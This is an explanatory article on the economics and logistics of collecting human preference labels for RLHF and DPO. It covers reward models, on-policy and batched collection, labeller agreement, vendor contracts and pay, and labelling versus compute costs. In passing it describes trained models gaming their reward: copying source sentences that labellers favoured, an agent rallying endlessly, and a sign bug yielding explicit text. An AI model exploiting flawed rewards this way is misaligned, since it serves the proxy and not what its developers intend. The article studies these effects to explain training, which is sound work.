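# The cost of human feedback on a model's own outputs in preference alignment

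## What does it mean to train a model on human judgments of its own text?

Preference alignment is a family of methods for training a language model on judgments of which of two answers is better. Developers apply it to models that already write fluently, to shape qualities that nobody knows how to express as a formula, such as tact or clarity. Its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), gained wide attention with ChatGPT in 2022. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers now use it alongside other techniques in the later stages of training, chiefly reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

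Paid people have traditionally made the judgments, usually on text from the model being trained or a closely related one. As training changes the model, it stops writing the answers that people judged, and labels on those old answers can mislead later training. New labels take time and money, and how often developers must buy them depends on which training steps need human judgment and which need only new text.

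### Policies, demonstrations and comparisons

A language model takes some text and gives a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of a word. It produces an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text and repeating. Multiplying the probabilities of the drawn tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) framed the problem this way in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, some of the earliest work of this kind on large pretrained language models. The setting is simpler than most reinforcement learning, in which an agent such as a robot acts repeatedly and the world changes after each action. Here there is normally one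 prompt, one answer and one score.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any preference training and teaches the model to imitate example answers. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations written by hired labellers for the SFT stage of InstructGPT, the OpenAI system whose methods ChatGPT inherited.

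To compare two answers, a labeller only has to recognise the better one, whereas a demonstration requires someone who can write a good answer. Suppose the prompt is "My bread didn't rise. What went wrong?" One answer explains that yeast is a single-celled fungus that turns sugar into carbon dioxide. The other says the yeast was probably dead and suggests a ten-minute test, stirring a spoonful into warm sugared water. The labeller picks the second. The resulting record contains the prompt $x$, the winning answer $y_w$ and the losing answer $y_l$.

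The winning answer in a comparison isn't necessarily good or even correct. It may only be less bad than the other, though Lambert points out in the chapter *Preference Data* that models can still learn from such pairs. People could instead rate each answer out of ten, but Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numbers. On synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as exact scores.

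### Turning comparisons into scores

Training needs a number for each answer, and comparisons supply only winners and losers. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one answer beating another depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

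Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for the two answers' scores, $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$. The symbol $\succ$ means "is preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, each is preferred half the time. An answer that leads by one point has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by three points has a 95% chance. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes nothing. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, likened the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. Building chance into the formula is sensible because people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' trained labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

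A reward model estimates these hidden scores. Developers typically take a copy of the language model, remove the final layer that produces token probabilities, and attach a new layer that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters, written $\phi$, to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[\log \sigma(m)\big], \qquad m = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)$$

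$D$ is the set of human comparisons, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it, $r_\phi$ is the reward model's score, and $m$ is the winner's lead over the loser. A comparison's loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner one point above the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner one point below. Reducing the average loss therefore raises winners' scores relative to losers' scores.

### What the policy maximises

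With a reward model in hand, training can change the policy so that its answers score higher. Pure score-chasing goes wrong, though. Ziegler and colleagues noted that in a task rewarding positive sentiment, an unconstrained policy would drift into incoherent text. So the standard objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

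Here $\theta$ denotes the policy's parameters, $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the model after SFT. $D$ now supplies only prompts, and $y\sim\pi_\theta$ means that the answers come from the current policy, not from a stored file. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. An answer that training has made ten times more likely than it was under the reference carries a penalty of about $2.3\beta$, so $\beta$ sets how strongly changes from the reference are penalized. The penalty also keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate.

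Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to pursue the same objective without a separate reward model. Their derivation starts from the fact that the objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy $\pi^*$ is the reference model, tilted towards high-scoring answers. $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, there to make the probabilities add up to one, and it is far too expensive to compute. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the score in terms of the policy:

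$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two scores for the same prompt, and both scores contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term cancels. With the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, what remains is a score computed from the policy's own probabilities:

$$s_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

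Putting $s_\theta$ where the reward-model loss had $r_\phi$ gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w) - s_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The ratio inside $s_\theta$ measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls when the preferred answer's ratio rises relative to the rejected answer's. This can happen even when both answers become less likely, if the rejected one drops faster, which Lambert's textbook describes as common in practice.

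DPO's formula matters for cost because both answers come from the dataset $D$ and no term requires a new sample from $\pi_\theta$. Plain DPO can therefore run from start to finish without the current model generating any text. Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline begins with people judging samples from the reference model, but they observed that in practice one would like to reuse public datasets. When the model that produced such a dataset is unavailable, they first train the reference model to imitate the dataset's winning answers, which narrows the mismatch between the two models.

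### One round of RLHF

To train InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had the model write between four and nine answers to each prompt, which a labeller then ranked. Ranking is quicker than judging pairs separately, since a ranking of four answers contains six comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36. They fitted the reward model to rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The comparisons within a ranking are not independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them together as if they were, the reward model overfitted after a single pass.

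Policy training used another 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The policy wrote an answer, the reward model scored it, and the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely, with the KL penalty applied. The improved policy could then write new answers for labellers to rank in another round.

Ouyang and colleagues described this as a loop that can continue indefinitely, but reported that most of their comparisons came from the SFT models and only some from PPO-trained ones. So even the standard example of RLHF relied mostly on judgments of text from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning.

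### The reward model already saves labels

In principle, a person could judge every answer the policy writes during training. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (2023) presents this as the ideal form of RLHF but calls it usually infeasible because of the cost of keeping people in the loop. The reward model exists largely to avoid that cost.

Christiano and colleagues made the case with simulated robots and Atari games, where an agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their system followed much the same cycle as the one above. The agent acted, people compared pairs of clips one to two seconds long, a reward model learned from their choices, and the agent trained on the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. The team estimated that learning a separate reward model reduced the amount of human interaction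 by a factor of roughly 1,000.

On eight robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough to train agents that performed nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned substantially in most games, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. The team also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

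Language models can also be trained with far fewer human judgments than scored answers. Ziegler and colleagues' policies produced two million answers in a training run. People made 5,000 comparisons for tasks about writing style, or one for every 400 scored answers, and 60,000 for summarisation, or one for every 33.

Training on human judgments depends on extrapolating from answers that people judged to answers they didn't. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, one Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and rallied endlessly.

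### New text is cheap, new labels are not

On-policy sampling means drawing training answers from the current model or a very recent version of it. On-policy labelling means having people judge such answers. The two are often confused in papers because a phrase like "online training" can cover both.

The PPO step samples on-policy throughout. All two million of Ziegler and colleagues' training answers were newly sampled from the model being trained when the reward model scored them, and the sampling took only computer time. But on-policy labelling needs people to read the answers, so its cost grows with each one.

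Fresh text can be judged without fresh human labels. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, considered human feedback during training out of reach for most open-source groups, so they fitted a preference model to public datasets and used it to judge new samples from the policy. In a Google DeepMind study, *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) simulated the human choices with a reward model trained on real human feedback. Experiments like these can show that training on the model's current text helps, but not that people have to judge it. Much of the evidence for "on-policy" training comes from such experiments.

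### When the labels arrive

Developers can collect labels at different points in training. In offline collection, people finish all the labelling before preference training starts. In batched collection, people label a set of answers, developers train the model on those labels, and the new model writes the next set of answers. In online collection, people keep labelling while the model trains.

Asghari and colleagues compared offline, batched and online methods on up to 200,000 simulated choices. The offline method took every answer from the starting model. After every 25,600 choices, the batched method retrained the reward model and the policy from their starting points on all the data so far, then took answers from the new policy. The online method adjusted both models after every 64 choices. They noted that shorter intervals between batches give better results but take a lot of computing,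 because both models are fully retrained each time.

Human labellers create scheduling problems that a simulator doesn't. In Ziegler and colleagues' online runs, the team kept at least 1,000 requests waiting with a labelling company, refitted the reward model 19 times during training, and paused policy training whenever the labels fell behind schedule. Weekly updates are easier to manage and suit vendors who deliver labels in weekly batches. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated Anthropic's reward models and policies about once a week with new human feedback. They called this "iterated online" training, though by the definitions above it is batched. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses "online" even more loosely, for any method that can collect further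 comparisons adaptively. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that most existing RLHF pipelines are offline, working from a dataset collected in advance.

The meaning of "on-policy" varies just as much. In reinforcement learning, it requires the data for each update to come from the latest version of the policy. For preference data, as Lambert explains, people use it more loosely for text from the current family of models, so comparisons of an SFT model's answers count as on-policy for the RLHF stage that follows. Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe from 2024, uses the term even more broadly, since only some of the answers in its "on-policy" pairs came from the model in training and the rest came from a pool of other models.

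The strict sense would make human labels obsolete after a single update, faster than any labelling workforce could replace them. The softer sense lets one batch of labels serve a whole stage of training. How long a batch can be used before its labels lose their value is an empirical question. Lambert regards on-policy preference data as important but concedes that the need for it "is not well documented".

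## Why is collecting the labels slow?

Most of the delay comes from finding and training labellers, checking their judgments, waiting for a batch to come back, and retraining the model so it can write the next answers to judge. Choosing between two short answers is often quick. Detailed accounts of the slower work come from a 2019 OpenAI experiment, Meta's 2023 Llama 2 project, and Lambert's description of how labs buy labels from vendors.

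### Labelling while the model trains

Ziegler and colleagues came close to strictly on-policy labelling. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, while workers at the labelling company Scale AI judged its latest answers. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book in either a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts from a dataset called TL;DR. Labellers picked the best of four answers, so they had to read the prompt only once for all four.

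The team wanted more of its labels early in a run than late. If $N_0$ is the number of labels in hand before training, $N$ the total planned and $f$ the fraction of training completed, the policy could continue only when the team had at least

$$\ell(f) = N_0 + (N - N_0)\big(1-(1-f)^2\big)$$

labels. Halfway through a run, that meant three-quarters of all the labels due during training. Each of the 19 retrainings of the reward model started afresh, with one pass through every label collected so far.

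The extra effort of collecting labels online made no visible difference on the style tasks. With 5,000 comparisons each, the online and offline models tied on cheerfulness, and the online model was preferred 52% of the time on descriptiveness. On summarisation, with 60,000 labels each, the online model beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, by majority vote of three labellers. These figures come from the paper's results table, but its introduction gives 71% for Reddit.

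Even the lower figure shows that one trained model clearly beat another, but it is weaker evidence about which method is better. Ziegler and colleagues warned that training runs varied considerably and that repeating them with human labellers was expensive. They thought the online model's lead on an automatic measure of summary quality might be "largely noise". In the human evaluations on Reddit posts, the model trained on 60,000 labels lost to one trained on 30,000 in 60% of cases, which is hard to explain except by luck in training.

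### How labellers came to reward copying

During training, the team missed a flaw in the winning summaries. The model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. It copied with some skill, skipping greetings and other preamble, and labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. But they liked its summaries less than those produced by a crude rule that copied the first three sentences.

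The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying. A copied sentence is usually true, and a labeller can check for copying quickly. When the researchers examined 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only to imitate human summaries. The labellers' preference for copying was reasonable, but it wasn't what the researchers wanted to reward.

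Fast labelling made poor labels harder to catch. Scale tested its freelancers by mixing the real questions with benchmark questions that its trusted labellers had already answered. The benchmark questions used text from the starting model, so as training changed the policy's outputs, it became possible to tell the benchmark questions from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have been trained on that person's labels. The team sometimes discovered a drop in label quality well after a run had ended.

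Even the offline experiments used labels collected under the fast-turnaround system, so comparing online and offline training doesn't show how offline training would have done with slower, more careful labels. Quality control also required extra labels, because workers had to answer test questions and Scale discarded the output of those who failed. For a short training run, these extra labels could easily outnumber the ones the experiment needed.

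### From continuous labelling to batches

Engineering was the other source of trouble. Label collection, reward-model training and policy training ran together as one distributed system, and a bug in any of them broke the whole run. The researchers often had to switch to offline training to find and fix a bug, then switch back. One bug reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so with the reward reversed, the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed only after it had finished.

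Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the right compromise was to collect labels in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trained. Labellers could take far longer over each batch, and researchers could work on the reward model without changing anything else.

OpenAI adopted the plan in its next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The researchers alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining on everything collected so far. They also supervised the labelling much more closely. Labellers went through paid training, and before reading the original post they wrote down what they understood each summary to mean, which exposed ambiguities that the post would have hidden. Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool so the researchers could compare answers.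 Labellers had a chat room for difficult cases, and the researchers held office hours and occasional video calls.

On one set of comparisons, the resulting labels matched the researchers' choices 77% of the time, while the researchers matched one another 73% of the time. This result can't be attributed to batches alone, because the training and supervision changed at the same time. Longer collection also meant that labellers' standards might drift over the months. To detect this, the researchers included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. The labellers' preference stayed roughly constant.

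### Fourteen weekly batches for Llama 2

Meta collected labels in batches on a much larger scale for Llama 2, a family of language models whose weights it released in 2023. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports 1,418,091 comparisons, collected in 14 weekly batches. For each comparison, an annotator wrote a prompt, read two answers, chose one and marked how much better it was.

Collection took time to reach full speed. The first batch held 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, and the first seven together supplied only a fifth of the total. Touvron and colleagues attribute the growth to hiring more annotators and to the annotators becoming more familiar with the work. Annotators also had more to read, as the average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because the team deliberately collected longer conversations.

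The team used the labels to train five successive versions of the RLHF model. Before each new round of tuning, they gathered comparisons of the latest models' answers, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on text unlike its training data. People can't judge a new model's answers until that model exists, and the next round of tuning can't start until they finish, so hiring more labellers shortens only the labelling step.

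Meta kept the pattern for its next generation of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds, each with new preference labels. The team trained its reward model on all the comparisons available but used only the latest batches for DPO, so older labels could still help train the reward model after the team stopped using them to train the policy directly.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent schedule, for Meta's customisable chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. It covers 15 versions of the underlying model. Eight of them followed the public launch, between August 2024 and April 2025, at a rate of about one a month, and each update went through a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users. The preference batches analysed in the paper are dated 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, so they were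 25, 31 and 41 days apart.

Nie and colleagues also tested a reward model on later batches. The September model matched annotators' choices in 72.5% of that month's comparisons of replies in recorded conversations, but in only 57.2% of October's and 55.8% of November's. In live conversations, where annotators chatted with the character themselves, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than chance. Adding each new batch to the training data restored accuracy on that batch without reducing it on earlier ones.

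These numbers support the habit of buying new labels, at least for this product, but they don't isolate the effect of the changing model. Some of the conversations came from real users, whose interests may have shifted over the autumn, and the replies came from a pool of models and from rewrites, not just from the latest version.

### Better models make harder comparisons

As Llama 2 improved, annotators more often found both answers about equally good. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs they marked "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply, and the share with a clear winner fell. Reward models also judge close pairs less accurately. The figures below show how often each of Meta's two reward models picked the answer annotators had preferred, as a percentage of test comparisons of the kind it specialised in.

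| How much better annotators found the winner | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Both models' accuracy was only a few points above chance on the closest pairs. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chat model, so low accuracy on the closest pairs may do limited harm. But annotators still spend time on close pairs, which make up more of each batch as the chat model improves.

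Some of the difficulty was deliberate, because Touvron and colleagues asked annotators to start with simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, and the Llama 3 team made its prompts harder after each round. Bai and colleagues found that their preference model was less accurate when both answers scored highly. They named several possible causes that they couldn't separate with their data: good answers may differ in subtler ways, the training set contained few good answers, and two high-scoring answers tend to have similar scores.

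Two answers from the same trained policy are especially hard to compare. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time when comparing a supervised model's summary with a human-written one, but only about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same RL-trained policy. On-policy labelling produces many pairs like the latter. Meta's teams drew the two answers from different models. Touvron and colleagues did this for diversity, but it probably also made the differences easier to see.

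### When labellers disagree

Published agreement figures vary with the task, the choice of workers and the number of options.

| Study | Options (agreement by chance) | Labellers with one another | Labellers with researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Four (25%) | 38–46% | 38–46% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two (50%) | 72% | 73% on average |
| Bai and colleagues | Two (50%) | Not given | 63% |

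Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, so carelessness can't explain all the disagreement. One summary might leave out an important point while the other is badly written, and sensible people will rank those faults differently. Discussion helps a great deal. Stiennon and colleagues reached about 95% agreement on comparisons they had talked over, but it is impractical to discuss each of a million pairs.

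Teams can try to hire people who share their judgment. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that OpenAI's InstructGPT project generally turned away applicants who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Bai and colleagues instead chose workers for the quality of their conversations with the model, hoping that people who wrote well would also judge well. These workers agreed with the researchers 63% of the time, which Bai and colleagues called poor, but crowdworkers still preferred the models trained on these labels.

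Another remedy is to ask several people about the same pair. Suppose each labeller independently picks the better answer with probability $p$. The majority of three labellers is then right with probability

$$3p^2 - 2p^3$$

which gives 81% when $p$ is 72%. Stiennon and colleagues tried this on part of their data, and the majority of three raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. The gain may have been smaller because labellers shared some of their mistakes, or because the researchers' own choices were an unreliable standard.

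This remedy takes many more labellers when the comparisons are close. Under the same assumption of independence, the majority of five labellers who are each right 85% of the time will be correct in 97% of cases. If each is right only 65% of the time, matching that takes nearly forty people. Stiennon and colleagues found roughly this range in labellers' agreement with researchers, from about 85% for their best labellers on the easiest pairs to about 65% for their weakest on the hardest.

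A reward model can learn from labels that are sometimes wrong, because the errors average out across many pairs. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one label per comparison so they could cover more comparisons. When they removed the least confident labels or those from the least reliable workers, the reward model generally got worse.

Nie and colleagues tested whether extra labels per pair help by having three annotators judge each pair. They trained one reward model only on pairs where all three agreed, and another on a single randomly chosen label per pair. On test pairs with unanimous labels, the two models scored 70.9% and 71.0% respectively, against 66.8% for an untrained baseline. A model trained on all three labels for every pair, including conflicting ones, scored 70.6%. The two extra judgments therefore did not improve training. They were valuable for testing, because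 the trained models looked barely better than the baseline on test pairs with only one label. Nie and colleagues caution that they studied how engaging a reply was, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

*PrivacyAlign* (2026), which concerns whether AI agents leak personal information, also required more judgments for test data than for training data. Its team collected at least three for each test item and at least two for each training item, and asked more people when there was no clear majority.

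More labels can't fix every kind of disagreement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up a preference on the spot, especially about values, and that the resulting errors are biased in particular directions. If so, averaging more labels can produce a confident but wrong answer. Excluding highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Ziegler and colleagues had suggested changing the question instead, by asking labellers to describe a problem with a summary. Two people who disagree about a summary's worst fault may still agree that the faults they each found are real.

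### Buying labels from a vendor

Most of these projects ran inside large companies. Lambert describes buying preference data from an outside vendor, based on experience of a fast-moving market. Vendors have a limited supply of skilled people and tend to favour big customers and famous names, so a newcomer may have to wait. After signing a contract, the two sides still have to agree on detailed instructions that cover awkward cases and set priorities. Some vendors delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

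For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and programming, a team has to book labellers weeks ahead. This makes on-policy labelling hard to schedule. The team may realise that it should wait and label its next model's answers instead, but the vendor has already assigned its workers and can't always move the date.

In Lambert's example, a contract worth about $500,000 provides weekly deliveries of data for six weeks. The early weeks go largely to calibration, and the team should expect to throw out a larger share of those batches than of later ones. It hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week, so its training code and evaluations must be ready before the first delivery, since data that doesn't fit the pipeline tends to go stale. A team that isn't ready may spend the last weeks of the contract paying people to compare answers from models it has little confidence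 in.

Lambert notes that buying human-written demonstrations is less urgent than buying preference labels. The demonstrations don't have to come from the model in training, so they don't lose value in the same way when that model changes.

Many new teams skip human labeling and use AI feedback or an existing reward model. For example, *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, used prompts from the public dataset that Bai and colleagues had released four years earlier for its RLHF stage, but none of the dataset's human choices. An open reward model scored the new answers.

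## What do the labels cost?

When a team buys comparisons, it pays mainly for people's time. The bill depends on how many comparisons the team wants, how long each one takes, what the labellers earn and how much the vendor keeps:

$$C = R \times \frac{n\,k\,t\,w}{s}$$

$C$ is the total price, $R$ the number of rounds, $n$ the number of comparisons in a round, $k$ the number of people who judge each comparison, $t$ the hours each judgment takes, $w$ the hourly pay, and $s$ the share of the price that reaches the workers.

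Suppose a team wants 50,000 comparisons, each judged by one person who takes five minutes and earns $30 an hour. That is about 4,170 hours of work, or a full week for a hundred people, and $125,000 in wages. If workers receive two thirds of what the team pays, the team pays $187,500, or $3.75 per comparison. Five rounds of the same size cost $937,500.

Five minutes per comparison is a reasonable guess for long answers. The average example in Llama 2's last batch is 1,008 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, which takes about three minutes to read, and the annotator also had to write the prompt. Comparing video clips takes much less time. Christiano and colleagues' 900 backflip comparisons took less than an hour, so at the same pay each would have cost no more than five cents. At $3.75 each, Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons would have cost about $5.3 million, though Meta may have paid a very different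 amount.

### What fresh labels multiply

On-policy labelling adds rounds, but five rounds don't have to cost five times as much as one. A team could split its 50,000 comparisons into five batches of 10,000 and still pay $187,500. It would pay $937,500 only if every new model needed 50,000 new labels because the old ones were no longer useful. Meta's practice for Llama 3 fell between these two cases, since its old comparisons were still partly useful.

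Fresh labels can also cost more per comparison, because two answers from the same well-trained policy are often hard to tell apart. At the example's rates, a majority vote of five labellers costs about $19. A very close pair can require nearly forty labellers for the same reliability, which costs almost $150. Few teams would pay that for a training label, and Nie and colleagues' results suggest that extra judgments are worth buying mainly for test sets.

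### When an expert needs an hour

The price rises much faster when the answers need expert checking. A mathematician may need an hour to judge which of two long proofs is better, twelve times as long as in the first example. If the mathematician also earns three times as much, each comparison costs 36 times as much. The table applies the formula to 50,000 comparisons a round, with workers receiving two thirds of the price in every case.

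| Illustrative case | Price per comparison | One round | Five full rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeller, 5 minutes, $15 an hour | $1.88 | $93,750 | $468,750 |
| One labeller, 5 minutes, $30 an hour | $3.75 | $187,500 | $937,500 |
| Three labellers, 5 minutes each, $30 an hour | $11.25 | $562,500 | $2.8 million |
| One expert, 1 hour, $90 an hour | $135 | $6.75 million | $33.75 million |

Hardly any team would buy 50,000 expert comparisons five times at that price. A team with a fixed budget would buy fewer, or ask its experts for feedback that stays useful longer than a comparison of two answers.

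Lambert calls a $500,000 contract small and says that getting the most out of human data can cost millions. At the example's rates, $500,000 would buy about 133,000 five-minute comparisons or 3,700 expert ones. A first-time buyer may pay less, because vendors often discount the first batches so that training teams will keep buying.

### What labellers earn

Hourly pay varies too widely for one figure to represent the whole market. The job board AITraining.jobs compiles *The AI Training Rate Card* from public listings for this kind of work. Between 7 November and 4 December 2026, the median advertised rate for mathematics and science work open to US residents was $90 an hour, which the table uses for the expert. The platform Invisible advertised a median of $37 for that work, and AfterQuery $114. The gap between platforms was widest in law, medicine and finance, where Surge AI's median was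 $300 and Volga Partners' was $24.

These advertised rates don't show how many hours anyone gets. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor, a company founded in 2023 that recruits professionals to train AI models, claimed an average of $86 an hour on its website and about $2 million a day in payments to its experts.

A union and an advocacy group surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* and found a median wage of $15 an hour. Two thirds of the workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. The survey also covered other data work, such as rating search results, so $15 isn't a going rate for comparisons. The difference between $15 and $86 probably has a lot to do with which workers are counted, because generalists who rate everyday answers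 and specialists who test a model's legal reasoning work in almost separate markets.

### What the vendors' revenue pays for

Mercor took in $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of that revenue came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Mercor has told potential investors that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among its top customers.

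Mercor paid about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *揭秘Mercor* (周, 2026), a Chinese article that draws on The Information's reporting. The article also puts Mercor's second-quarter gross margin at 33%, which is consistent with that share. Two thirds of $614 million over six months is about $2.3 million a day, close to the figure Mercor had claimed on its website. The worked example uses Mercor's two-thirds share, but other vendors may pay contractors a larger or smaller share.

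The $614 million is not a measure of spending on comparisons. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes a business that sells evaluations, help with post-training and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. Mercor bought Deeptune in 2026 for its work on these simulations, which recreate hundreds of business applications. Such training environments have become a large market of their own. Barber and Denain, in a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them in a year.

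The tasks have changed too. The journalist Josh Dzieza spoke to more than 30 workers for *You Could Be Next*, an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine that appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026). Some wrote rubrics, which are detailed checklists of what a good answer must contain. Others wrote model answers, explained their reasoning step by step or looked for requests the model couldn't handle. Teams of professionals role-played whole companies, producing a hundred or more documents for a fictional business, in one case a mining firm considering a move into data centres.

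The shift from comparisons to rubrics makes economic sense because experts' time is expensive. A comparison covers only two answers, whereas people or a machine can also use a rubric to grade the next model's answers. Developers therefore don't have to pay experts again in every round, although a rubric can become too easy or turn out to omit something important.

### Does labelling cost more than computing?

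In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang estimated that data labelling in 2024 cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing used to train leading models. They compared the total estimated revenues of major labelling vendors, such as Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox, with the total cost of training top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

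The two totals don't cover the same activities. A vendor's revenue includes sales of data for experiments, for unreleased models and for customers who built none of the models on the list. The computing total includes only the final training run of each released model, as Zhu and Kang acknowledge in a footnote.

Final runs are a small part of what developers spend on computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. If other developers had the same ratio, counting all of that computing would reduce Zhu and Kang's ratio of labelling costs to computing costs from 3.1 to about 0.3. One company's spending in one year can't establish the figure for a whole industry, but it is enough to undermine the claim that labelling costs more than computing.

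The ratio could also be higher. Zhu and Kang cite a report that put Scale AI's 2024 revenue at about $870 million, but SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, puts it above $1.4 billion. This difference affects the ratio less than the choice of computing costs does. Even if Scale AI had been the only vendor in the total, using $1.4 billion would raise the ratio only to about 5, or to 0.5 with all research computing included.

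Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew by a factor of 88 between 2023 and 2024, largely because of Mercor. The industry's total can't have grown that much, because Mercor's annualised revenue had risen from $1 million to $100 million, which is still small beside Scale AI's $870 million. The 88 may be an average of separate companies' growth rates, which would give a small firm's growth as much weight as a large firm's.

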